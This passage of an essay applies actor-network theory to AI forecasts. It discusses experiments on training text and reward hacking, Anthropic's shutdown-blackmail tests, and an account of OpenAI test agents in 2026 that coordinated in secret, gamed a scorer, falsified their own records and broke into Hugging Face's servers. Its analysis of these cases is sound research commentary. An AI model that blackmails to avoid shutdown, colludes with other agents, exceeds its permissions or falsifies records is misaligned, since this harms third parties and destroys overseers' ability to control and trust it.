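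The figure of superintelligence is easy to confuse with a working system because, in Latour's view, things become real by degrees, as Aramis did when its motor ran. A bestseller about superintelligence makes the figure better known, which is a different kind of gain from getting a motor to run. One way to tell the figure from a system is to imagine that everyone forgot about both tomorrow. The figure would be gone, but a working system in a data centre would keep running until somebody switched it off.

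### Two essays by chief executives

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how two AI companies present artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It draws on two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words).

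Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each man denies being a prophet but goes on to predict the future. Each makes AGI look like the next stage of history rather than something a few companies have decided to build. Each admits that there are risks but fits them into an optimistic story. And each makes companies like his own seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses. Barkett argues that two competitors have good reason to sound different, so the resemblance probably comes from their shared position and not only from their personalities.

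That may be right, but two essays are too few to establish it. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. A useful comparison would be essays by academics or retired engineers who expect AGI but do not sell it. If those essays use the same rhetorical moves, the companies' position explains less than Barkett thinks.

Barkett also draws on the sociology of expectations to argue that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to arrive. But Barkett acknowledges that close reading shows only what is in the essays, not how anyone received them. A researcher following the actors would look for an engineer who changed jobs after reading Amodei, or an official who copied a phrase of Altman's into a policy paper. Without such traces, the researcher could not say that the essays had done anything.

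The same gap affects Barkett's claim that such visions close off alternatives, so that slower or differently governed development is never discussed. It may be absent from the two essays, but people argue for it openly elsewhere, including the campaign group Pause AI US, which wants an indefinite global halt to the most advanced AI development.

### When the machine reads the forecast

Unlike a forecast about electric cars, a forecast about AI can affect a future system without persuading any person, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, some of which is about AI.

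Shanahan and Singler (2024) describe this possibility in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*. They examine two long conversations that Shanahan, a computer scientist, held with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, in which the model took on a series of roles, including a future Buddha. They trace its imagery to scriptures, science fiction and online forums. They also discuss "hyperstition", a word that theorists at Warwick University coined in the 1990s for a fiction that helps make itself real.

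In Shanahan and Singler's account, the stories about AI in a model's training text determine which characters it can play. People who publish stories about benevolent AI could therefore make later models more benevolent. Citing Latour, Shanahan and Singler call the model an actant because it influences the network it belongs to. Its output may also end up online, where developers collect text to train the next model.

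They suggest that their two conversations are already evidence that models tend towards kindly roles. This evidence is weak because Shanahan steered the model throughout. They also report a contrary view that a model exposed only to benevolent characters may be less capable, and perhaps even easier to tip into the opposite role. Experiments would settle such questions better.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported an early experiment in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, and asked readers to treat it as preliminary. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other saying that Claude never did it. Neither set contained a demonstration of reward hacking. They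 then trained existing models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that invited cheating.

Their largest model cheated on 4.7 per cent of tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1 per cent after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5 per cent after the second. A smaller model went from 4.1 per cent to 7.2 per cent after the first set or 2.9 per cent after the second. Not every model followed this pattern, since one cheated no more after the first set and another cheated no less after the second.

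Hu and colleagues then put some of the models through realistic post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant. This removed almost all the increase in the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the test meant to grade the model's code. Some milder effects remained but were weaker. They had also used a very large amount of text, up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about one habit of one model.

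### Training models with and without talk of AI

Tice and colleagues went further and trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on that text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added about 1 per cent of invented documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

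The test had 4,174 questions like the one about Agent-4. Each offered one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action, one that goes against what the developers intend. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

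| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations they did not mention. The documents about bad behaviour added six points on the questions they covered and nothing on the rest. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51 per cent could come from a model with bad tendencies or from one that was mostly guessing.

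The filtered model is the best evidence about the effect of what people have written, because the other two were trained on documents invented for the experiment. Removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed 9.3 per cent of the main training text, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as stories about murderous computers, so the drop can't be attributed to gloomy forecasts alone. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, so they don't know how much the rates would vary by chance.

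After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Yet the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may find it easier to train a habit out of a model whose training included many examples of it. When they added the documents about bad behaviour only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. So the effect of a frightening story may depend on when it enters a model's training.

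### Whether science fiction taught Claude to blackmail

Anthropic has offered this kind of explanation for the behaviour of its own models. In 2025 its researchers put models into invented scenarios in which a company was about to shut them down, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. *Teaching Claude why*, published by Anthropic, reports that the highest rate was 96 per cent, for Claude Opus 4. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as attributing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

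The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then fell back on what it had learned about AI in general, most likely from science fiction. They also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

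This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but it does not show that stories caused the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not report training a model without science fiction to see whether it still resorted to blackmail. They also found a remedy that did not rely on stories about AI. They trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22 per cent to 3 per cent or less. Tice and colleagues' results make Anthropic's explanation more plausible, though they tested far smaller models that only answered questions.

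*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the experiment by Hu and colleagues as a reason to limit public discussion of especially novel or catastrophic AI threats. If forecasters took this advice, the expected effect of a forecast on machines would determine what people get to read. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests filtering such material out of the training text instead, but warns that this may make the model less capable. Filtering seems better, since engineers and governments need to read warnings to act on them. Adding good examples to the training text may be better still, since it did more than filtering in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

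### Whether a forecast can make itself true

One objection is that none of this bears on whether a forecast is true. A company that predicts AGI to raise money may still be right. Barkett deliberately leaves accuracy aside and asks how outsiders could contest the companies' visions.

The objection is sound for most forecasts. A forecast's origins can affect how much weight it deserves, but less than critics often suppose. If a company would have announced that AGI was near regardless of what its researchers had found, the announcement gives outsiders no reason to raise or lower their estimate.

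Performative forecasts are the exception. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. An analyst who looked only at the bank's accounts would have wrongly expected it to survive, because the rumour helped cause the failure. Shanahan and Singler describe a stranger case, in which an AI agent called Terminal of Truths announced on social media that it would keep writing about "Goatseus Maximus" until the writing brought it into existence. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency of that name, and its market value passed 500 million dollars in just over a week.

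Belief can almost entirely determine the outcome in these cases, because a bank fails if enough depositors leave and a coin is worth what people will pay for it. An AI system also has to function, which belief alone cannot ensure. The electric car Callon studied had the state electricity company's backing, but its catalysts still became contaminated.

Even a forecast that helps bring about its own outcome may still be unlikely to come true. Suppose an automated researcher would have a 10 per cent chance of arriving by March 2028 if nobody had announced a date, and the announcement attracts money and staff that raise the chance to 15 per cent. The forecast would still have an 85 per cent chance of being wrong. Someone who followed the announcement's effects could learn something about the extra five points, but would have to estimate what the same people would have done without it. They would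 learn little about the original ten points, which depend on how hard the research is.

A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. In mid-2025 someone might have inferred from the 96 per cent figure that later Claude models would keep blackmailing engineers in the same test. Anthropic changed its training in response to the problem, and it says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in that test. It adds that its checks cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

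Forecasts of hostile AI could in principle come true because AI systems are trained on them. The experiments suggest that this effect is real but modest in the models tested, and that developers can offset much of it. They provide no direct evidence about a superintelligence, whose training might be quite different.

A forecast that comes true does not necessarily vindicate the forecaster. Suppose a philosopher argues in a book that an AI pursuing a goal would resist being switched off, and a later model resists because it learned from the book that AIs do. Her prediction will have come true, but her argument may still be wrong. Engineers could fix resistance learned from books by changing the training data, but resistance that came from pursuing a goal would require changing how the model pursues goals. To find out which kind of resistance they had, they could retrain the model without such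 books. Tice and colleagues did something similar with their small models, and each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

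## The claim that no machine breaks free of its network

Tommaso Venturini, a researcher at the University of Geneva who had written several papers with Latour, uses actor-network theory to make a forecast about AI in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thinks the "singularity", the moment when AI breaks free of its human creators, is improbable. He rejects the picture of a machine that acts against the people who built it, which is what philosophers have in mind when they expect an AI to resist shutdown. He expects the trouble to come from the advertising business that pays for most online platforms.

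### Latour's earth-moving machine

Latour died in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Venturini had to work out what Latour might have said about it. He found only one paper by Latour devoted to AI, *A dialog with Richard Powers in Honor of HAL* (Latour and Powers, 1997). Powers is an American novelist, and HAL is the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The two writers ask the reader to imagine them as strangers exchanging electronic messages over several months.

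In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to guess which is which. In the passages that Venturini quotes, Powers worries that if a machine without a mind could pass by imitating thought, people may only be imitating it too. Latour does not share the worry. He proposes a Turing test for shovelling, in which anyone could spot the earth-moving machine because it shifts tons where a labourer shifts kilos. He says we build machines to be more powerful than we are, and asks why anyone should conclude from this that machines are escaping and dominating us.

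Latour also objects that the test separates both contestants from everything that makes them intelligent. In a 1997 newspaper interview about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, he said that humans were playing on both sides. Kasparov drew on centuries of chess tradition, and the computer drew on a store of past games and millions of hours of programmers' work.

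His question about domination is a good reply to someone who thinks a machine will rule people simply because it is stronger. Excavators have long been stronger than labourers, but they don't rule them. However, this rules out only one bad reason for expecting machines to escape, and there may be better ones. An excavator also has a driver, who decides where each load goes. Latour returned to Turing in *The Powers of Fac Similes* (2008), which compares Turing's article on the test with Powers's fiction, but he was interested there in how to write realistically about things, so most of the forecast is Venturini's own.

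### From a network to a forecast

Venturini does not number his steps, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nothing acts alone, because every action is the work of a network.
2. Today's AI systems depend on an enormous network of people, companies and machines.
3. Throughout history, people and their technologies have become more dependent on each other, and nothing has ever broken free.
4. So AI will not break free of its makers.
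5. So people should worry less about a rogue machine than about the industries that put AI to use.

The claim about today's systems is a description, and Venturini supports it well. He lists what chatbots needed before they could work, including internet users' posts, repurposed graphics chips, and low interest rates that made experiments easier to fund. He adds the workers, many in poorer countries, who label training data, and the evaluators who judge a model's answers. Engineers call a model's learning "unsupervised" when nobody has labelled the examples, but Venturini points out that the human work has only moved elsewhere. A researcher could document every item on his list without taking a view about the future.

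Researchers can use the claim that nothing acts alone as a rule of method, and look for whatever helps an actor to act. But Venturini needs the claim to hold for machines that nobody has built, so he has to treat it as metaphysics. He quotes Latour's line that "existence is action", along with the example of the gun, and applies both to AI. However, the principle would be true whatever happened. An AI that had seized every power station in Europe would still depend on the power stations. Because the principle fits this outcome as well as a peaceful one, it gives no reason to think either is more likely.

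The forecast therefore rests on Venturini's lesson from past technologies, that "nothing ever breaks free from anything". Actor-network theory could not have supplied the forecast, because it requires researchers to say nothing about things that have left no trace, which also forbids dismissing them. Arguing from past cases is reasonable as long as the new case resembles them in the respect that matters. Ploughs and looms did not choose their next step, whereas a developer may give an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions on a computer) a goal and leave it to work out the steps for days.

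Venturini's own conclusion also weakens this part of the argument. He writes that science and technology are always bound to defy our expectations. If so, history is a poor reason to be confident that one particular surprise will never happen.

His confidence may come partly from a preference for things that depend on many others. He explains that Latour thought such dependence was right, and valued religious images and scientific facts more highly for the human work that went into them. Someone can share that preference and still doubt that future AI will depend on many others.

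### Dependence and obedience

"Breaking free" can mean no longer needing anyone, or it can mean no longer doing what one's makers want. Venturini shows at most that AI will always need someone, but people who fear a rogue machine are mainly worried that it will disobey.

As Venturini himself says, people are not self-sufficient either. City dwellers need others to bring in food, water and heat and to take away waste. Yet people often defy those they depend on. Sailors who mutiny still need the ship and its stores. The American colonists kept buying British goods after they threw off British rule. HAL cannot run without the ship and kills the crew anyway. The film cannot establish that such a machine is possible, but it does show that depending on others is compatible with disobeying them.

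Callon's account of the scallops, the classic case study in actor-network theory, includes a betrayal of this kind. The fishermen's representatives agreed to leave the young scallops in the bay until they had multiplied. One Christmas Eve, a group of fishermen dredged them up, even though their own future income depended on the scallops.

The Morris worm is also a precedent. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of machines. Although the worm depended entirely on other people's computers, Morris could not call it back.

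A system can also depend on somebody other than its makers. If a thief copied a model's weights and ran them on his own servers, the model would depend on the thief for electricity and would no longer need anything from the company that trained it.

An AI system's dependence on its network does give its makers some power. A company can cut off the computers that its model runs on, provided that it notices the problem in time and can bear the losses. But Venturini's own history weakens his claim, because he describes people and technologies growing ever more dependent on each other. The more a company relies on a system, the more it loses by shutting it down. Nobody can simply turn off a national electricity grid, for example, because so many people depend on it, even though the grid does nothing to resist.

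Venturini has good reason to reject the myth of the golem that takes over from its creator and needs nobody. But the fears he wants to dispel are often about machines that still depend on others. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 plots against the company that built it while working for that company and running on its computers.

### A criminologist who expects more autonomy

In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Gian Maria Campedelli of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy starts from the same theory and expects machines to become more autonomous. He wants criminologists to study AI agents as part of society instead of treating AI only as a tool that researchers and criminals use. He takes from actor-network theory the rule of describing people and things in the same terms, and the idea that things alter the intentions people try to carry out through them. He also revives Woolgar's 1985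 call for a sociology of machines.

Campedelli is concerned with large numbers of AI agents interacting with each other. He does not claim that AI agents have minds, and he leaves open whether AI will ever match human intelligence. Drawing on recent reviews of AI safety, he explains that interacting agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or cooperate in ways that harm people. In one real case he gives, pricing software in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high without anyone intending it. In an experiment he cites, GPT-4 agents hid instructions in ordinary-looking text.

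Venturini relies on the part of actor-network theory that says every action needs a network, and Campedelli on the part that counts anything that makes a difference as an actor. Campedelli writes that interaction between machines is the first kind to involve no living thing, but this leaves out the people who run the servers, pay the bills and set the tasks. Venturini focuses so much on the people behind the machine that he says little about what the machine may do with their support.

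Both forecasts could come true, since AI agents could do more damage every year and still need electricity. But Venturini and Campedelli give opposite advice on whether to worry about how AI agents behave, and readers cannot use actor-network theory to decide between them. Latour's professor praises other social theories for "saying substantive things about what the social world is made of". Actor-network theory is designed to leave such things out, so Venturini had to base his expectations on the history of technology and Campedelli had to base his on AI safety research.

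Two astronomers who apply the same laws of motion can also make opposite forecasts about whether a comet will hit a planet, but they will agree once they share their measurements. Venturini and Campedelli could share all their evidence and still disagree, because actor-network theory has no rule for predicting a network's next state from its present one.

### Whether chatbots can teach each other

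Some of Venturini's 2023 claims are specific enough to check. He argued that machines can improve by competing with each other only at tasks where success is easy to define, such as chess or attacks on computer security. It is hard to define what makes a text interesting, so "you cannot just let two chatbots discuss to improve their conversation". He thought developers need a huge number of people to produce examples for that.

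Venturini was partly right, since models still did worse on METR's longer tests when a task called for judgement. But models now do some of the work that he reserved for people. In December 2022, before his article appeared, Anthropic described a method in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a list of written principles, and its judgements help train another model. In experiments Hu and colleagues reported in 2025, a model wrote the documents that made other models cheat more or less often. People still chose the principles and designed the experiments, which fits Venturini's view that human work moves rather than disappears. But both cases conflict with his claim that people have to write what the models learn from.

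The exception he allowed also matters more than the limit he described. He accepted that machines can train against each other in computer security, where a disobedient AI could do immediate harm. Even if two chatbots never made each other better conversation partners, that limit would not protect computers from such an AI.

Venturini also predicted that models would soon write posts for people to pick and share in the hope of pleasing recommendation algorithms. He expected the posts that spread to be more likely to influence the training of new models, and he feared that advertising would eventually steer what AI learns. Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that promoted a cryptocurrency on social media, is one example of the first half of this prediction. To check the second half, a researcher would have to find out how developers choose their training text. They can choose it by something other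 than popularity, as Tice and colleagues did when they selected text for their models by subject.

Even if Venturini is entirely right about advertising, that is no evidence against rogue machines. A city can have both floods and burglars.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

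The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later took part in the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

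In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But in the reasoning they wrote out before acting, many predicted that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI explains that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

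The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to review about 1,300 records of agents' work, and they warn that it made errors they may have missed. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which supports Venturini's doubts about leaving judgement to machines.

None of the agents broke free of its network in Venturini's sense, which is that of a single machine cutting its ties. They still needed OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs once its security staff saw what was happening. But their dependence did not keep them obedient. They made new connections, first to each other and then to the internet, through a service that OpenAI had provided for their work.

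### A test that invited cheating

One reading of the incident attributes it mostly to the test and the organisation that ran it. OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited in the required way. OpenAI had not taught its agents to stop safely when a task was impossible, and some agents had budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it.

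The agents also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' reasoning was also not running during the agents' tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

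People missed warnings as well. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realize how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI writes in the technical report quoted by Axios that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should have".

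This reading fits Venturini's advice to use laws and economic incentives against an industry instead of looking for a way to unplug a machine. Officials have started to do so. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. Campedelli warns of a "liability gap", in which it becomes hard to blame any person for what an AI agent does, but these officials readily identified a company to question.

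Most of the evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's safeguards. At OpenAI's request, they considered whether the test had contributed to the attack. A faulty test is also a convenient explanation for a company, because the company can fix the test.

### What the agents did

The other reading attributes the attack mainly to the agents, since nobody had told them to attack anyone. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and then joined it. One paused because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

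The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn about the scorer. Callon's vocabulary fits this well, since the recruiters linked themselves to other agents and changed what those agents were working on.

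Some agents developed a way to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of the records contain small tests of it. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is only mildly reassuring, because people investigating the agents would have to rely on the same records.

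Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and left, although they were taking the same test as the others. So the test did not determine what every agent would do. But refusal was rare. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack soon joined it. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because copies of one model can give different answers to the same prompt.

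Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had since said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. This makes it harder to blame one company's mistakes for this, though different companies may make similar ones.

Latour would probably reject both readings, as he rejected both sides of the argument about guns. On his view, an agent with an impossible task, a large budget and hundreds of other agents to talk to is a different actor from the same model answering a customer's question. This describes the incident well, but an engineer can't work out from it what to change. An evaluation tests the model and its surroundings together, so to separate their effects she would have to vary the surroundings while keeping the model the same, then vary the model while keeping the surroundings the same.

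OpenAI achieved its hundredfold drop by varying the surroundings, which suggests that they matter a great deal, though the added instructions work by changing what the model does. The incident is a poor test of the difference between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 5 per cent share is not evidence of better behaviour without knowing how many Sol agents OpenAI had started.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. If the test and the missing safeguards were mostly to blame, such incidents should become rare as companies remove impossible tasks and turn on their monitors. Companies should expect trouble in other settings too if the main cause was the agents' conduct. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. In September, after OpenAI had announced stronger controls,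 an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter. That is a single case, and OpenAI had said in August that some of its research systems still needed upgrades. In July, as Venturini's account would suggest, the company could have stopped the agents at any time, but it began to do so only eleven days after they set up their message board.

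## Procedures and deliberate speculation for uncertain entities

Companies and governments often have to act before anyone can settle a dispute like the one over the Hugging Face attack. Latour and Callon both addressed this problem around 2000, when European politicians were struggling with mad cow disease, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops. Each proposed a procedure for dealing with something whose nature or effects are uncertain. Some designers and sociologists have since used actor-network theory more boldly by inventing things and seeing what people do with them.

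### Admitting a newcomer

In *Politics of Nature* (French 1999, English 2004), Latour objects to the usual arrangement in which scientists establish the facts and politicians then apply people's values to them. He would replace it with a "parliament of things", where spokespersons for people and for things argue about which newcomers to live with and on what terms. A newcomer might be a virus, a dam or a chemical.

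Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature*, a reader's summary of the book's closing pages, lists the steps of Latour's procedure. The assembly first takes the new entity into account. This requires perplexity, which means letting something unexpected trouble its members instead of explaining it away, and consultation, which means finding out who should have a say about it. The assembly then puts things in order. In the hierarchy step, members rank the new entity against everything they already live with, and in the institution step, they settle its place and stop disputing it. Latour adds a power to follow up, so that members can use what they learn in one round in the next. He takes perplexity and institution from what people usually call facts, and consultation and hierarchy from values, so neither scientists nor politicians can complete the process alone.

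Mad cow disease shows what can happen when officials wait for a settled fact. *Acting in an Uncertain World* (Callon, Lascoumes and Barthe, 2009) reports that English vets raised the alarm in November 1986, but the authorities took no preventive measures until July 1988. Epidemiologists confirmed in 1992 that cattle caught the disease from feed made from animals, and officials did not accept until 1996 that people could catch it. In Latour's terms, the authorities could have started consulting farmers, feed makers and doctors in 1986, while everyone was still perplexed.

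This scheme suits a cattle disease better than an unbuilt AI system, because the vets had sick animals to examine. *Outline of a Parliament of Things* (Latour, 2018) says that the parliament merely takes into account "what already exists among us". OpenAI's planned automated researcher therefore can't be a candidate for admission, though the company's existing "research intern" can. Latour also wants the assembly to be sceptical of everyone who speaks for others, including scientists who speak for things. A thing's unexpected behaviour can show that its spokesperson is wrong, but an unbuilt system has no behaviour against which to check what people now say on its behalf.

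The procedure has one advantage for hypothetical systems. If the assembly rejects a candidate, someone can propose it again in a later round. An assembly could therefore leave superintelligence off this year's agenda without declaring it impossible.

### Decisions that stay open

A book by Callon and his co-authors, first published in French in 2001, includes a case from Sarthe in western France. Villagers near a high-voltage line there complained of headaches, insomnia and a fire-engine siren that went off by itself, and they began to list such cases. Specialists had studied electromagnetic fields for twenty years and could neither prove a danger nor rule one out.

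Callon and colleagues call the public argument over such a case a "hybrid forum". It is a forum because anyone concerned can join in, and hybrid because the participants include experts, politicians and lay people, and their questions range from physics to ethics. Lay people can contribute more than their opinions. At a Japanese citizens' conference on gene therapy, a clinician handed round his patient consent form, confident that it was good. The citizens found it incomprehensible, and one pointed out a shocking sentence that asked patients to leave their bodies to medicine if the treatment went badly.

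The book distinguishes uncertainty from risk. Callon and colleagues speak of risk only when a decision maker can list all the options, describe the people and things that would make up the world under each, and work out how they would interact. Probabilities, including those based on personal judgement, apply only to events that someone can describe precisely. Under uncertainty, "we know that we do not know", and we know little else.

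For decisions under uncertainty, Callon and colleagues also propose replacing the traditional single, final decision by one person in authority with a "series of rendezvous", at which many people make smaller decisions and revise them as they learn more. A French law on nuclear waste worked this way. It set up research into deep burial, surface storage and transmutation (turning the waste into other substances), required regular reviews and left the choice among them to a later law. In the meantime, people simultaneously watch for warnings, investigate and take temporary measures. Callon and colleagues want decision makers to take the most pessimistic hypothesis seriously without assuming that it is true. They reject the idea that precaution means doing nothing until a product has been proved safe.

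Following the lawyer Marie-Angèle Hermitte, they argue that the greater the uncertainty, the larger the first measures should be, and that officials can relax them later. Their example is slaughtering every animal that ate the same feed as the sick ones. Relaxing that policy would not restore the animals already killed.

Temporary measures can also outlive the reasons for them. In October 1998 the French government restricted vaccination against hepatitis B because of a suspected link with multiple sclerosis. Between 1996 and 1999, the number of vaccinations fell to a ninth of its earlier level. In March 2000 a group of experts ruled out a high risk, but not a low risk for some people. The government kept the restrictions. Callon and colleagues explain that the shortcomings of medical check-ups in schools had largely prompted the decision, and that the government had been unable to improve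 the check-ups. People who want a measure to be reversible should therefore say when it will lapse and who would have to renew it.

Callon and colleagues admit that they have not fully solved another problem, which is that precaution calls for early action but a forum needs time. They suggest having the procedures in place and running smoothly before an emergency. This is sensible but would not have helped much in July 2026, because the OpenAI agents went from setting up a message board to attacking another company in less than two weeks.

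### What a forum at a lake left out

In a chapter of the companion to actor-network theory that Blok and Farías edited with Celia Roberts, Emma Cardwell and Claire Waterton describe an attempt to put both books into practice. Poisonous algae were spreading on Loweswater, a lake in northern England, and many people blamed the local farmers. From June 2008 to December 2010, farmers, residents, ecologists and sociologists met every two months to discuss the problem. They agreed that nature is not self-evident and that they would debate every claim to expertise.

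At one meeting an official from the Environment Agency explained why it rated the lake's condition as only "moderate". The rating was supposed to rest on four kinds of evidence, but she admitted the agency had no data on fish. A farmer called this "guesswork science", and many of the others agreed. This was a success for the forum, because farmers, who could face penalties for breaking environmental rules, had found a gap in the official case.

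But the group never worked out how to investigate slurry, the liquid manure that farmers store in tanks and spread on fields, though many people suspected that leaking tanks fed the algae. Cardwell and Waterton think the participants avoided the subject because it would have revived the blame and perhaps ended the discussions. A later community project did make progress on the tanks, but anyone who read only the minutes of the early meetings might have concluded that slurry mattered less than it did.

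A forum on AI could have the same problem. Engineers who need to keep working together, or who hope to be hired by another company at the forum, may talk freely about AI in general but say little about a recent accident.

### Cardboard printers and talking radios

In 1982, Scandinavian designers put a cardboard box labelled "DESK TOP LASER PRINTER" in a newspaper's workplace. The typographers and journalists used it to work out how their jobs would change if they had such a machine. Alex Wilkie, a designer and sociologist, tells this story in the companion to show how design could extend actor-network theory. He thinks the theory has an "actualist" habit of describing what already exists, and that designers can add something new to a group and explore what becomes possible.

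*Made in Criticalland* (Ward and Wilkie, 2008) describes courses that Wilkie and his colleague Matt Ward taught at Goldsmiths, University of London. Their students learned to map the people and things around a product before changing it. One group mapped how a digital camera steers its owner towards conventional snapshots, then imagined a camera that took pictures at the wrong moment. But Ward and Wilkie found actor-network theory lacking when students turned to the future, and they cite Harman's criticism that it does not help anyone understand what an actor might become.

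Ward and Wilkie tried to fill this gap with an exercise. Students found one political, one economic, one social and one technological statistic, projected each ten years ahead, and described a world in which the projections had come true. Then they designed an object for people living there. Liam Healy started with figures on ageing, obesity and what people over 55 spend on their sex lives. He imagined a health service that prescribed sex as exercise, and he designed its leaflets and equipment. Ward and Wilkie would judge such work by whether it resonates with its audience, which is a reasonable test of a design but not of a forecast. They also concede that most of Healy's statistics could not be traced to a source.

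The sociologist Mike Michael has done the most to bring speculation into actor-network theory. His textbook, *Actor-Network Theory* (Michael, 2017), treats speculation as one of the theory's later developments, alongside what he calls the "research event". This is an encounter between researchers, participants and devices that may change all of them, and even the researchers' original question. An odd or unhelpful response is therefore worth following up, even if it fails to answer the question.

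Michael, Wilkie and others tried this with the Energy Babble, a radio-like device they gave to groups in Britain that were trying to use less energy. They made 36 and left them in place for three months. The Babble read out Twitter posts, figures on national electricity demand and messages from other users, mixed with often nonsensical sentences generated by an algorithm. Unlike a smart meter, it gave people no instructions. Wilkie describes this as composing a new situation. In an earlier stage, the team had recorded how people coped with existing energy monitors, including a designer who could not get hers to work because its signal did not reach her flat.

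Whether this still counts as following the actors depends on the stage. Latour's rule forbids analysts to add hidden causes, but the designers introduced the labelled cardboard box openly, and anyone could watch what the typographers did next. This trial left traces of typographers working with a box, but those traces could not show whether a real printer would jam. The link is weaker still in Healy's project, since he followed some statistics for a while and then invented the rest.

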